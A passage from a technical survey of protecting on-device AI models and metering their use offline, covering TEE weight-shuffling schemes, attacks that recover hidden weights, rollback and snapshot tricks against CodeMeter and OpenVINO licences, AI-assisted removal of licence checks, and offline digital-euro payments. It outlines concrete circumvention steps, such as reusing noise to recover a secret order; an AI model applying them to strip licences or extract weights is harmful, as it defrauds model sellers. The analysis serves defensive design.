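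Wang and colleagues measured how often a 6.7-billion-parameter model correctly predicted the next token, first with all five tasks licensed and then with only two.

| Task | All five tasks licensed | Only health and maths licensed |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 47.2% | 45.6% |
| Maths | 65.8% | 62.2% |
| Email | 60.7% | 28.0% |
| Code | 71.7% | 24.8% |
| Stories | 55.9% | 23.5% |

SecNeuron clearly reduces a model's accuracy on unlicensed tasks, but some ability remains. Wang and colleagues say that it keeps accuracy on these tasks below 25%, but accuracy on email is higher than that here. On a 27-billion-parameter model, a customer without a code licence could still predict 50.8% of code tokens correctly, compared with 82.0% for one with full access. In one example, a model that scored just over 35% on code could no longer write a meaningful program. It is less certain that a model scoring 50%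 would also fail to do so.

SecNeuron prevents customers with health and maths licences from combining their keys to unlock the coding task, because the developer picks each group's key at random. But customers who between them hold licences for all five tasks can rebuild the whole model. Wang and colleagues treat this as outside SecNeuron's scope and suggest adding a TEE if the developer wants to prevent it.

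Neither AdaLoc nor SecNeuron can meter usage once customers have the key, because they can save the unlocked weights and run them as often as they like on any number of machines. Metering therefore requires keeping the secret where customers cannot read it. With SecNeuron, a developer can charge separately for code and medicine, but cannot limit a customer to 1,000 medical questions or revoke access to a task if the customer has kept a decrypted copy.

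### A small secret inside the TEE

DarkneTZ, a design from 2020, kept a model's last layers in the TEE and ran the others on the ordinary processor. At the time, TEEs were too slow for the whole job. Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *TransLinkGuard*, put the slowdown for a language model run entirely inside one at about 50 times, mainly because most TEEs cannot use the graphics chip. (FlexServe avoids this by protecting the phone's AI accelerator as well.)

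A thief can get around DarkneTZ by copying all the exposed layers and training replacements for the few hidden ones. Li and colleagues tried this on RoBERTa, a small language model, using 1% of the training data. The resulting model identified the sentiment of film reviews correctly 92.9% of the time, compared with 94.0% for a model stolen with no protection at all.

TransLinkGuard hides very little data, but the hidden part affects almost every layer. It shuffles the rows of the model's weight tables and keeps the correct order in the TEE. To see why this works, take a layer that multiplies three inputs, 2, 5 and 1, by the weights 10, 20 and 30 and adds up the results:

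2 × 10 + 5 × 20 + 1 × 30 = 150

If the developer shuffles the weights to 30, 10 and 20, the same inputs give the wrong answer, 130. The TEE knows the secret order, so it rearranges the inputs to 1, 2 and 5, and the answer is 150 again. Real layers have thousands of inputs. For 4,096 inputs, the number of possible orders has about 13,000 digits, so a thief cannot try them all.

The customer could work out the order by comparing the data that enters the TEE with the data that leaves it. The TEE therefore adds random noise before sending data to the graphics chip and removes the noise's effect afterwards. This is possible because multiplication treats the two parts separately:

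(data + noise) × weights = data × weights + noise × weights

The TEE subtracts the last term, which it or the developer computed in advance. The noise has to be new each time, like the key in a one-time pad, an unbreakable cipher.

TransLinkGuard uses a different order for each layer, so data has to pass in and out of the TEE throughout the model. *CoreGuard* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses one order for all the locked layers and also shuffles each layer's outputs into the order the next layer expects. The TEE then has to rearrange the data only once, halfway through the model. Li and colleagues chose the halfway point because a thief who wants to avoid the TEE must then retrain at least half of the weights. If the TEE rearranged the data just before the last layer, the thief would need to retrain only that layer.

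The CoreGuard tests compare all three designs on Llama 3 8B. The thief has the full training data for a reading-comprehension task, and the last column shows how often their retrained copy answers correctly. The amounts of data are for producing one token from a text of 128 tokens.

| Design | What the TEE hides | Share of the calculation in the TEE | Data moved in and out | Thief's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
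| No protection | Nothing | None | None | 75.9% |
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 2.9% | 0.5 MB | 73.8% |
| TransLinkGuard | A different order for each layer | 0.008% | 636 MB | 11.9% |
| CoreGuard | One order for all locked layers | 0.0002% | 20.5 MB | 10.0% |
| All weights hidden | Everything | All | Not measured | 9.7% |

Li and colleagues assume that a phone can move about 1 GB per second between the TEE and the graphics chip. At that rate, the transfers would take 0.6 seconds per token with TransLinkGuard, adding a minute to a 100-token answer, and 0.02 seconds per token with CoreGuard, adding two seconds. These are estimates, because neither team timed its design on a real device. When run with the TEE, the models protected by each design were almost exactly as accurate as the originals.

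The thief in these tests has the stolen file and plenty of training data but does not use any other model. This is an odd handicap, because a real thief can download one for free.

### How public models reveal the shuffle

Most developers build their language model by fine-tuning a public one, which changes the weights only slightly. In *Game of Arrows* (2025), Wang, Dong and colleagues used the similarity between the two models' weights to undo the shuffling, with an attack called ArrowMatch.

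Shuffling moves whole rows or columns of a weight table without changing the numbers inside them. Each row or column can be pictured as an arrow. Some protection schemes also multiply each arrow by a secret number, but this changes only its length. ArrowMatch pairs every shuffled arrow with the arrow in the public model that is closest in direction. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the correct match was at an average distance of 0.0006 and the next closest was at 0.80, on a scale where unrelated arrows are about 1 apart. The thief puts the arrows back in order and then briefly trains the model on less than 1% of the original data to correct their lengths.

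ArrowMatch paired over 98% of the arrows correctly. On average, the stolen models were 1.67 times as accurate as models a thief could build without seeing any weights. With a completely unprotected model, the figure was 1.70. The attack worked on all five schemes that Wang and colleagues tried, including TransLinkGuard. They left out CoreGuard because it hides the weights in the same way. Their largest model had only 1.5 billion parameters, but nothing in the method seems to depend on size.

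*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* describes a 2026 attack on systems like TransLinkGuard. Unlike ArrowMatch, it needs no public model, so it can work even against a model that was trained from scratch and has no released relative. Fresh noise for every query would have to be multiplied by the weights first, and doing this in the TEE brings back the slow work that the design was meant to avoid. A practical system may therefore prepare a fixed set of noise patterns and mix them in new proportions for each query. An attacker who learns the set can filter out any mixture. They then send in test data that is zero everywhere except in one position, see where the non-zero number comes out, and repeat this for every position in every layer until they have the whole order.

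Recovering one secret order in a model 4,096 numbers wide takes 4,096 tests per layer. A usage meter would hardly hinder this, since 40 paid answers of 100 tokens each send data through every layer about 4,000 times.

### The replies, and the replies to the replies

Wang and colleagues followed ArrowMatch with a defence, ArrowCloak, which changes the arrows' directions by adding a different multiple of one secret arrow to each of the others. The TEE removes the effect with fairly little computation. Against ArrowCloak, ArrowMatch did only about 10% better than a thief who could see no weights, and the model ran 2.83 times faster than one kept entirely in an SGX enclave.

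ArrowCloak lasted about a year before *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) broke it by exploiting its "low-rank" structure, which means roughly that the additions are all multiples of a few arrows. ArrowCloak and CoreGuard both came with a security argument based on learning with errors, a problem that cryptographers believe is very hard. But the argument only rewrites the thief's task as an example of that problem, so it shows that solving the problem would be enough to steal the model but doesn't rule out an easier way.

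*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) uses a single algebraic form to describe the common ways of disguising weights. From this form it derives a systematic attack on the whole family and two new kinds of disguise meant to stop that attack.

Other defences are too new to judge. In *LoRO*, Xiong, Sun and colleagues cover all the weights with a mask built from a small amount of secret data. They report that a thief does no better than one who sees no weights, and that the model takes 1.49 times as long to run, compared with 112 times inside a TEE. The mask is again low-rank, though, which is worrying after what happened to ArrowCloak. In *SLIM*, Wang, Guan and colleagues describe earlier schemes as either secure and slow or fast and insecure, and present their own as an exception.

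TEESlice, introduced in *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) and developed further in *TEESlice* (2024), keeps all the privately trained weights inside the TEE. Earlier designs train a private model and then decide which parts to hide. TEESlice starts with a public model, keeps its weights fixed, and trains small added pieces, called slices, on the developer's private data. The public model runs on the graphics chip, the slices run in the TEE, and the data passing between them is encrypted. The TEE also spot-checks the graphics chip's results in case the customer has altered them. A thief who copies everything outside the TEE gets only the public model. In the 2023 tests, thieves did about as well against TEESlice as they would have without seeing any weights.

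CoreGuard's tests seem to contradict this, because TEESlice gave no protection at all in them. The results differ because CoreGuard assumes that the thief wants the main model, which is private and valuable, and TEESlice leaves that part exposed. A developer who has specialised a public model for, say, legal contracts should therefore prefer TEESlice, while one who has trained a large model from scratch is probably better off with an enclave that holds the whole model.

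### Putting the meter in the protected part

Unlike a key, a protected part can count queries, because the model gives useful answers only if the data passes through the TEE each time. Li and colleagues noted that anyone can copy and misuse a model once its key is out, and designed TransLinkGuard to approve each request separately. Neither TransLinkGuard nor CoreGuard includes a counter, but adding one looks straightforward. The program in the TEE would check and lower the balance before rearranging the data or, in TEESlice, before running the slices.

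The natural unit to charge for would be the token, since generating a 100-token answer sends data through the trusted execution environment (TEE) at least 100 times. The TEE receives only columns of numbers from the middle of the model, so it cannot detect where one question ends and the next begins, but it can count the tokens those numbers represent. It should charge per token rather than per pass, because one pass can carry several questions.

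The balance still needs a counter that resists rollback. Even Intel's counters were slower than the transfers CoreGuard makes for one token, so the TEE would have to deduct tokens in batches.

Rollback could do more harm here than it did to MLCapsule, where the customer gained free queries but never saw the weights. If the TEE keeps its prepared noise in a sealed file next to the balance, restoring an old copy makes it use the same noise twice. The customer can then subtract one masked result from the other, which cancels the noise and leaves the difference between two sets of data, arranged in the secret order. The customer's own graphics chip produced both sets, so they can work out the order and unlock the model permanently. Two clones that load the same file would reveal the order in the same way.

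## Commercial licence systems: OpenVINO, CodeMeter and Intel On Demand

Developers have had several licence systems they could buy instead of building their own. Intel's OpenVINO licence system, made for AI models, keeps the licence record on the seller's server. CodeMeter, from the German company Wibu-Systems, can count uses inside a USB stick. Intel On Demand is a usage meter built into some of Intel's server processors. Of the three, only CodeMeter can count individual queries offline, and Intel has stopped developing the other two.

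### OpenVINO: a licence check when the model loads

OpenVINO is Intel's toolkit for running AI models on its hardware. Intel's guide *OpenVINO Security Add-on* describes an extension for selling such models. The developer encrypts the model and writes the licences, the software vendor runs the licence server, and the customer runs the model on their own hardware in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. One company can be both developer and vendor.

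The guide's example is a 30-day licence for a face-detection model. The customer sends the developer an identifying certificate. The developer creates a customer-specific licence from this certificate, the 30-day limit and a signed description of the software that the customer's virtual machine should be running. The developer records the licence in the server's database, then sends the customer the licence file and the encrypted model.

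Whenever the customer loads the model, their virtual machine contacts the licence server, and the model loads only if the server confirms the licence. As with Offline Model Guard's withheld key, restoring old files doesn't help the customer get around the licence check, but every start requires an internet connection.

Besides time limits, Intel mentions a limit on the number of times a user can run a model. This probably limits loads rather than queries, because the licence check takes place when the model loads, and the model then answers requests as they come. A customer who had bought ten runs could load the face detector once, leave it on and process a million photographs. To sell 1,000 queries, the developer would have to add a query counter.

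The customer may be able to extend a single run even further by using a virtual machine, because they can save the running machine, including its memory, and resume it later. If they saved it just after the model had loaded, they could apparently resume it after the licence expired, unless the software checks the licence again while the model is running.

A developer who added a counter would also struggle to store it safely. The customer's computer must have a TPM, but the virtual machine uses a software TPM. In Intel's setup instructions, this virtual TPM keeps its contents in an ordinary folder on the customer's disk. The setup copies some data from the real TPM into the virtual one, but a counter in the virtual TPM would still return to an earlier value whenever the customer restored an old copy of the folder. The owner of the physical computer can also read an ordinary virtual machine's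 memory, and so could copy the decrypted weights. In a separate article, Intel describes hosting the model in a TEE too, which would protect the weights much better.

Intel no longer maintains the add-on or accepts fixes for it. A developer who adopted it now would have to take over its upkeep.

### CodeMeter: a counter in a dongle

CodeMeter is a general system for licensing software. Makers of industrial control software such as Siemens and Rockwell Automation use it. It stores licences in a "container", which can be a dongle, an encrypted file on the customer's disk or an account on Wibu-Systems' own server. The dongle is usually a USB stick with a smartcard chip inside, but it can also be a memory card or a chip built into a device.

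Wibu-Systems' *CodeMeter Developer Guide 7.0* (2019) describes a licence option called a Unit Counter. The seller sets its starting value, up to about 4.29 billion, and chooses which actions lower it and by how much, from 1 to 9,999 units at a time. The guide's examples are function calls and print jobs. A model seller could load 1,000 units and deduct one per query, or deduct more for longer answers.

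The customer can lower the counter, but raising it requires a master dongle that the seller keeps. The chip in the customer's dongle stores the count and does the subtraction, so restoring a backup of the computer doesn't reset the counter. Running ten copies of the program gives the customer no extra usage, because all ten draw on the same counter. A customer who buys a new laptop can move the dongle to it.

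Lost dongles are a bigger nuisance. A customer may report one lost with 900 queries on it, receive a replacement and then find the original. Wibu-Systems can lock a lost dongle, but the lock takes effect only when the dongle next contacts one of the company's time servers, which a dongle on an offline computer may never do.

Each time the program needs something decrypted, the chip derives the key from the licence's settings, including the counter, so tampering with the counter produces the wrong key. When the counter reaches zero, the chip refuses access. Sarmenta and colleagues wanted a similar count-limited key from the TPM, but sellers can already buy this one. Wibu-Systems also lets the seller cap the number of encryptions in any 30 seconds to hinder attacks on the keys. If each query needed one such operation, the cap would also slow down a customer who was collecting answers to train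 a copy of the model.

The weak point is the link between the dongle and the model. As with a TPM, the decrypted model has to be in the computer's ordinary memory, where the customer can copy it. If the dongle unlocks the model once and the program then sends it a command to deduct one unit per query, a customer can remove that command from the program. By default, Wibu-Systems' protection tool lowers the counter only when the program starts, so a seller who forgot to add a deduction for each query would be selling 1,000 sessions of any length instead of 1,000 queries.

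### A counter in a file

Sellers who don't want to ship hardware can use CodeMeter's software container, a signed and encrypted licence file. CodeMeter ties the file to one computer using a fingerprint calculated from that computer's hardware. The seller chooses how much of the hardware may change before the licence stops working, so customers don't need a new licence every time they replace a part.

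Like sealing, the fingerprint prevents copying to a second computer but not rollback on the first. Wibu-Systems' *Enforcing Licensing in Virtual Environments* (2021) calls resetting a virtual machine to an earlier state "a high risk" for licences based on time or usage. It also describes how a customer can duplicate a transferable licence. The customer activates the licence on one machine, saves a snapshot, deactivates the licence, activates it on a second machine, and then restores the first machine from the snapshot, which leaves a working licence on both.

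Wibu-Systems says in a marketing post that CodeMeter detects such jumps back in time and invalidates the licence. The post does not explain how the detection works, but instructions from one of the company's customers confirm the effect. According to COPA-DATA's *Soft Dongle breaks upon virtual machine snapshot restore in CodeMeter Version 7.10*, users who lose a licence this way must delete the broken container and restore the licence, which they can initially do twice.

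Restoring a snapshot after a failed update looks the same as cheating, and most readers of COPA-DATA's instructions are presumably honest. A determined cheat might still avoid detection by also restoring whatever the software uses to detect the rollback. A dongle is justified once the balance is worth a substantial amount of money.

### Selling to a site with no connection

Some customers, such as a defence ministry or a factory, keep their computers off the internet. OpenVINO's add-on does not suit them, because their computers would have to reach the licence server every time they load a model. The vendor could install a licence server inside the site's own network, but then the customer would control its database and could restore an old copy.

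CodeMeter handles these sites by exchanging files. The customer exports a request file that records the current state of their licences, and somebody carries it on a USB stick to a connected computer and sends it to the seller. The seller can see from the file how many units are left, and therefore how many queries the site has made, without seeing any of the queries. The seller then sends back an update file, which might add 500 units to the counter. CODESYS's *Wibu cmu Tool* documents a command-line program that creates the request files and installs the updates.

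An update file must not work twice. The container counts the updates it has received, which is probably how it recognises a used file. However, Wibu-Systems also offers an option for software containers that lets the customer import the same activation file any number of times on one computer. This helps customers who reinstall often, but it would be a mistake for prepaid queries, since the customer could presumably import the original 1,000 again.

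A seller can also avoid counting queries at such a site by using CodeMeter to license the program by the machine, by the month or by the number of people using it at once. For a large model, a licence for one server roughly limits the number of queries, because the server can answer only so many in a day.

The seller can also rely on the contract. Wibu-Systems lists one licence type in which the customer can reuse an activation code without limit, and only the contract states how many licences they may use. In another, the customer can exceed what they bought and pay for the extra later. A hospital or ministry that undergoes audits has a lot to lose by cheating, and it would hate to have a model stop mid-shift. For such customers, a contract and a usage report are probably better than a hard limit, but they are much less useful against thousands of anonymous buyers.

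### Flaws in CodeMeter and their fixes

In 2020, the industrial security company Claroty published six vulnerabilities in CodeMeter, which caused alarm mainly because outsiders might use them to take over factory computers. For a seller of prepaid queries, the most serious was a fault in how CodeMeter checked the signatures on licence files. An attacker could forge a licence that passed as one from a real seller, so a customer could have given themselves as many units as they wanted without restoring an old file.

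According to *Wibu-Systems CodeMeter (Update F)*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, this flaw affects only update files for one kind of software container, in versions before 6.90. The advisory does not list dongles as affected. Wibu-Systems had fixed all six flaws by version 7.10a, released in August 2020, and CISA knew of no public attacks that used them.

Security advisories are written for users who want the fix, but a customer who is cheating would rather keep the old version. CodeMeter lets the seller set a minimum version for each licence, which helps with new sales, but a customer who forges a licence could presumably leave that condition out.

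CodeMeter dongles are among the products affected by a flaw in Infineon security chips. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) shows how to recover a secret signing key from these chips by taking measurements while the chip computes a signature. Such chips go through the strictest security evaluations available, and Roche notes that people often consider them impossible to break. The flaw affects many Infineon chips, including some TPMs, and has a medium severity score of 4.9 out of 10, according to heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*. CERT@VDE, which coordinates security warnings for industrial products, advises users to install version 4.52 of the dongle's firmware.

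The score is moderate partly because an attacker needs physical access to the chip, and CERT@VDE recommends strictly controlling who can access the dongles. That advice doesn't help a seller when the attacker is the customer who holds the dongle. A stolen signing key may be enough to imitate a dongle, depending on how the seller's program checks it. The seller's own master dongles matter more because they create the licences, and CERT@VDE specifically recommends protecting them.

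CodeMeter can also put honest customers at risk, because it runs with high privileges on their computers. CISA's *Siemens Wibu CodeMeter Runtime* describes a 2025 flaw that let a local user open a file browser with those privileges from the licence-import window.

### Intel On Demand: a meter in the processor

Intel On Demand let companies pay to switch on features already built into their Xeon server processors. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*, a customer could unlock a feature permanently with one payment or pay according to use. Most of the features were accelerators for particular jobs, but they also included SGX, which MLCapsule uses.

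To unlock a feature, the customer's server writes a key certificate and then an activation file into the processor's permanent memory. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the processor uses the certificate to check the activation file, and the feature becomes fully active after a restart.

For customers who pay by use, the processor keeps a record that Intel (2022) calls a meter certificate. After 30 days of running, it might contain the following:

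| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Label | MTDB | Marks the start of the meter data |
| Processor number | A 64-bit number | Identifies the processor |
| Counter unit | 1,000 milliseconds | Each count is one second |
| Master counter | 2,592,000 | The processor has been on for 30 days |
| Counter for feature CC02 | 864,000 | The meter has recorded 10 days for this feature |

The meter records time, so a model seller would have to convert seconds into queries. If a language model needed the feature for 30 seconds per query, 864,000 seconds would correspond to 28,800 queries. But the meter counts all use of the feature, so the customer's other software could add to the same total.

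The certificate alone proves little, because a customer could edit the numbers in a copy before sending it to the seller. Its first field, which Intel calls a signature, is only the four letters MTDB. On processors that support attestation, the seller can check the numbers by requesting a signed hash of the memory that holds the meter data and comparing it with the certificate. The request includes a fresh random number, so the customer cannot reuse last month's signed response to hide this month's use.

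The certificate has no field for a limit. It lets the seller bill for usage afterwards, but a customer at a disconnected site could fail to send the certificate. The seller would need a contract that requires regular reports, or another product that the customer could get only by reporting.

TechSpot reports that Intel archived On Demand's public code repository on 10 November 2025 and no longer plans to support the project. The newer Xeon 6 processors do not have the feature, according to HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*. Tom's Hardware reports that customers mainly complained it was unfair to pay again to use circuits they had already bought. The metering itself does not seem to have been the problem. A model seller might meet less resentment, since customers already pay by the query for models on servers.

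Petrie proposed AI-chip licences for regulators that owners could renew without a network connection. These go further than a meter because the chip stops when its licence runs out. Petrie argues that manufacturers could add them to some existing chips through a firmware update, if the chip verifies its firmware, blocks older versions and has secure storage. Nvidia's H100 appears to meet these conditions. An owner could still attack a chip physically, but Petrie expects this to be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. That difficulty helps a regulator worried about large data centres more than it helps a model seller, who can lose a model to one customer who opens one machine.

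### Software checks when AI can rebuild the program

Software sellers have long relied on licence checks being tedious to find and remove. They ship programs as machine code instead of readable source code, and licensing tools add encryption that makes the code even harder to follow.

AI has made the work much less tedious. In October 2026, 404 Media reported that hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, a job that used to take teams of volunteers years. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that the task suits AI agents because they can automatically check their result against the original.

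Removing a licence check should be easier than rebuilding a whole game. The agent needs to understand only the code that lowers the balance, and its test is equally simple: whether the program still answers queries after the balance runs out. The comparison with games is imperfect because a tool like CodeMeter's keeps a program encrypted until a valid licence unlocks it. But a cheat can buy one valid licence, and the program then has to decrypt its code in the memory of the cheat's own computer.

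An agent that works out how the program decrypts a model's weights also makes them easier to extract directly, and one capable customer is enough to put them online. A software-only check may still stop most people from exceeding a $1.50 package of queries, but it is a poor way to protect a model that cost millions to train.

Rebuilding a program does not reveal a secret stored outside it. The source code of a CodeMeter application would show what it sends to the dongle, but not the keys inside the dongle's chip. *Metering cloud workloads at edge computing devices* (2024), a US patent, applies the same idea to a TEE. In its example, a customer buys 30 hours of language lessons and 3 hours of tests. The lesson program runs normally, but a piece it needs, such as a proprietary algorithm or special settings, stays inside the TEE with the meter. A customer who removes the call to the meter also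 loses that piece, as with a meter in the protected part of a model.

The seller has to choose that piece carefully, because an AI agent can also study the TEE's inputs and outputs. The agent could probably work out a few settings quickly, but privately trained weights, like those that TEESlice keeps in the TEE, should be much harder to reproduce.

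## Offline payments: limiting losses when a counter can be beaten

Every offline meter described so far relies on a counter, enclave, dongle or similar component that a determined customer might eventually break. Designers of offline digital money face the same problem, and some of their work looks at how to limit the damage after someone breaks a device.

Suppose a phone holds €50 that its owner can spend without a connection. The owner copies the phone's storage, pays €50 to one shop, restores the copy and pays the same €50 to another shop. Both shops are offline, so neither can find out about the other's payment. This is double-spending, and it uses the same rollback attack that restores a used query quota. Copying the €50 onto another phone and spending it from both is a cloning attack.

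### A wallet inside the phone's TEE

*TinyMLOps* (Leroux and colleagues) cites the offline payment design in *Towards a Two-Tier Hierarchical Infrastructure* (Christodorescu, Gu and colleagues, 2020). The design is for a central bank digital currency, digital money that a central bank issues to the public. Each user's phone runs a small wallet program inside its TEE. The central bank or another trusted institution runs a server that keeps everyone's online balance.

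| What the wallet holds | Purpose |
|---|---|
| A pair of signing keys | Sign payments |
| A certificate from the server | Shows that a payment comes from a genuine, registered wallet |
| The offline balance | Limits what the owner can spend |
| A counter of deposits and withdrawals | Stops the owner loading the same money twice |
| A counter of payments | Gives every payment a different number |
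| A log of payments received | Stops a payer using the same payment twice |

Suppose Anna makes her eighth transfer, moving €50 from her online account to her wallet. The server subtracts €50 from her account and sends a signed message containing the amount, the number 8 and her wallet's public key. The wallet accepts only a message numbered 8 because its counter is at 7. It adds the €50 and moves its counter to 8. The same message will not work again or on another phone.

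A query seller could copy this step to sell top-ups. The meter would need to protect only one number, instead of a list of every top-up it has accepted. But if message number 8 is lost, the wallet rejects all later deposits until it receives that message. The server should keep each message and resend it if necessary, which is safe because the wallet accepts each number only once.

Anna now pays Ben €20 while both are offline. Ben's phone sends her a request with the amount and his wallet's certificate. Anna's wallet checks that she has enough money, lowers her balance to €30 and raises its payment counter from 41 to 42. It does all this before releasing a signed payment, which contains the amount, both certificates and the number 42. Ben's phone checks the signature and Anna's certificate, and confirms that the payment is addressed to him and is not already in his log. If these checks pass,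 his wallet adds €20, which he can spend immediately without going online.

When Ben reconnects, he can move the money to his online account. His wallet lowers its balance and signs a withdrawal that includes the next number from its deposit counter, and the server credits him. If Ben has no secure hardware, he keeps Anna's signed payment and sends it to the server once he is online. The server checks that the signature is valid and that nobody has claimed the payment before, then credits him. It rejects claims for payments addressed to a wallet, so Ben cannot collect the same €20 once in his wallet and again by sending the payment to the server.

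The protocol relies on Anna's wallet, not the server, to check that it held the €20, and assumes that the wallet's storage cannot be rolled back. On a phone, this storage is typically a 4 MB area of flash memory with its own monotonic counter. If Anna extracted her wallet's signing key, she could sign unlimited payments, each with a new number, and the server would honour them all. The server could check whether claims against her wallet exceeded her deposits, but an excess would prove little, because she might have received the extra money offline from other people.

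### Certificates that reveal overuse

*Offline Count-Limited Certificates* (Sarmenta, van Dijk and colleagues, 2008) describes certificates that a holder may use only a fixed number of times. If the holder tries to exceed the limit, the other party will notice immediately, even without a connection. The scheme runs on an ordinary TPM 1.2 chip and adapts the log used for Sarmenta and colleagues' virtual counters.

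Suppose a bank gives Anna a voucher that she may spend once. Her TPM's counter stands at 200, and the bank writes this number into the voucher. She later takes the voucher to a bookshop, which sends her a random number. Her TPM raises its counter from 207 to 208 and signs a record containing the random number, the voucher's identity and the word "spend". Anna gives the bookshop the voucher and all the signed records from 201 to 208. The bookshop checks that no record is missing and that only record 208 mentions this voucher.

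Later, Anna tries to spend the voucher again at a café. Her TPM still signs record 215, but she has to show the café every record from 201 to 215. Record 208 shows that she already spent the voucher, so the café refuses it. Restoring an old copy of her disk would only leave a gap in the records.

Some electronic cash schemes use mathematics instead of trusted hardware to identify anyone who spends the same money twice. The café finds out about a cheat before it serves the coffee, but these schemes catch the cheat only afterwards. As Sarmenta and colleagues point out, that is no use if the cheat has disappeared.

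This makes payments slower and somewhat less private. In tests on two laptops, the TPMs needed 3 to 4 seconds per transaction. Sending the log takes longer the more Anna has used her counter, and the log shows the café how many transactions she has made. Sarmenta and colleagues suggest that users occasionally send their logs to a trusted server, perhaps at home at night. The server signs a statement of how often each certificate has been used, and the user then has to show only newer records.

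A query meter could use the same scheme, with an enclave in place of the café. The enclave would check the log and stop answering queries once the customer had used up the quota. But unlike the café, which somebody else owns, the enclave sits inside the customer's own computer.

### The offline digital euro

The European Central Bank (ECB) is preparing a digital euro for the general public. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would make online and offline versions available from the start. EU leaders want to agree on the law by the end of 2026, and the ECB plans a year-long pilot from the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *The digital euro’s offline test comes down to the second payment* (2026). The first digital euros could follow in 2029, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB enters next phase of digital euro development*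 (2026).

In the pilot design, each phone keeps its offline balance in a secure element, a protected chip separate from the phone's ordinary apps. When the payer and recipient bring their phones together, the payer's balance falls, the recipient's rises and the payment is final. As in Christodorescu and colleagues' protocol, the recipient can spend the money while still offline.

Onward spending makes a broken device more dangerous. *Perspectives on Objectives and Design Principles in Offline Payments with Central Bank Digital Currency* (2025), by Guiraud, Tundis and Winstel of Germany's central bank, calls double-spending a "structural risk" of such systems. Secure hardware can protect each wallet, but nobody can compare the wallets while they are offline. The central bank also has to trust the companies that make the hardware.

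One remedy would be to stop users from spending money they receive offline until they reconnect. *The Digital Euro and Its Token-Based Offline Modality* (Jager, 2025), an expert opinion for the EU's data protection board, describes a wallet with two balances, one for money from the bank and one for money from other users. While offline, the user could spend only the money from the bank. If Anna paid Ben with counterfeit money, he could not pass it on. A milder version would limit how many times money can change hands offline.

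The recipient of a counterfeit payment cannot tell it from a real one. *PayOff* (2024), a payment design based on the EU's proposed rules, describes an arrangement in which the central bank bears the risk of fraud. That seems fair to the recipient, who has done nothing wrong, but the central bank then needs some way to limit its losses.

The offline digital euro is to have its own holding limit as well as a limit on each transaction, according to a paper by the presidency of the Council of the EU. (The limits of €500 to €3,000 per person that the ECB has examined are for digital euros in general. They are mainly meant to stop people moving too much money out of their banks, as Crypto Valley Journal's *EU Council clears the way for digital euro* explains.)

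A cheat who has broken their own wallet can ignore its holding limit, but the honest wallets they pay still enforce theirs. If the offline limit were €300, a cheat with €30,000 of counterfeit money would need at least 100 wallets to accept it. Meeting 100 people in person would slow the fraud considerably. But Jager warns that software cannot reliably tell whether the other device is nearby, because a message from another continent looks the same as one from two centimetres away.

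Tracing a broken wallet is also difficult, because only the payer and recipient are supposed to know the details of an offline payment. *Offline Digital Euro* (2024) proposes a software-based design that detects fraud afterwards while hiding users behind pseudonyms. The ECB's pilot relies on the secure chip to prevent double-spending.

The same privacy probably makes it hard to help an honest user whose phone is lost or destroyed. The balance was stored on the phone, and the central bank has no complete record of what the user had spent, so the money is presumably gone, as it would be with cash.

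### Nobody on the other side of a query

A payment always has a recipient, who wants to be paid and so has a reason to check it. A recipient without a wallet also has to send the payment to the server to get the money, so the server eventually receives a record from somebody other than the payer. A query to a model on the customer's laptop has no such recipient. The customer asks the question, gets the answer and owns the only device with a record of either.

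Suppose a customer rolls back the balance to get 2,000 answers from a quota of 1,000, then goes online to buy more. The meter reports its stored count, which is 1,000. The seller has nothing to compare this with, so the account looks normal.

The seller could require the meter to sign its report, but the signature would prove only which meter produced the report. Christodorescu and colleagues' wallet can sign a statement of its balance and the number of its last deposit or withdrawal. The statement contains no fresh random number, so a customer could send an old statement signed before they spent anything. Adding a fresh random number would stop this, but a meter the customer had just rolled back would still sign the wrong count. The seller can threaten penalties for unreported use, but it must first detect that use.

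Sometimes a party other than the customer needs the model's answer. *TinyMLOps* gives the example of a face-recognition model that authorises a payment. The payment system may require proof that the result came from the unmodified model. It could also require a numbered receipt from the meter and send the receipts to the model's seller. If the same number appeared on two different results, the seller would know that somebody had rolled back or cloned the meter. This would work for identity checks or insurance claims, but hardly for a person asking a chatbot for dinner ideas, because nobody else needs the answer.

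### How much a broken meter costs

A seller can estimate its losses from cheating even if it cannot detect every cheat. Let *q* be the number of queries in a quota, *p* the price per query and *f* the fraction of devices whose meters customers have beaten. Each customer buys one quota per contact period, the time between the device's connections to the seller.

In the milder case, each broken device gains one extra quota per period. This could happen if customers falsely report that their laptop has died and the seller replaces the lost queries, but at most once a month. The average loss per customer per period is

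*f* × *q* × *p*

An honest customer pays *q* × *p*, so the loss is a fraction *f* of normal revenue. If 2% of customers cheat, the seller gives away queries worth 2% of normal revenue.

In the worse case, a broken device answers as many queries as it can compute. If that number is *u*, the average loss per customer is

*f* × *p* × (*u* − *q*)

For example, a vendor might have 10,000 customers who each buy 1,000 queries a month for $1.50, Google's old price. Each customer's PC would run MobileNet at the speed MLCapsule achieved, about 200,000 images a day, or 6 million in 30 days.

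| Per month | One extra quota | Unlimited use |
|---|---|---|
| Free queries per broken device | 1,000 | About 6 million |
| Their value per broken device | $1.50 | About $9,000 |
| Total if 2% of devices are broken | $300 | About $1.8 million |
| Total as a share of the $15,000 revenue | 2% | About 12,000% |

If beating the counter allows unlimited use, two PCs with beaten counters would give away more use than all 10,000 customers pay for. The loss is smaller with slower models. A language model that takes half a minute per answer can produce 86,400 answers in 30 days, so counters on about 1.2% of the devices would have to be beaten before free answers outnumbered paid ones.

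These figures value every free query at the full price, which exaggerates the loss. Somebody who labels 6 million photographs for nothing would probably not have paid $9,000 for it. The seller loses money when the cheat would otherwise have bought more queries, or when the cheat sells the answers to people who would otherwise have bought queries themselves. Neither formula includes the loss from a customer using the answers to train a substitute model.

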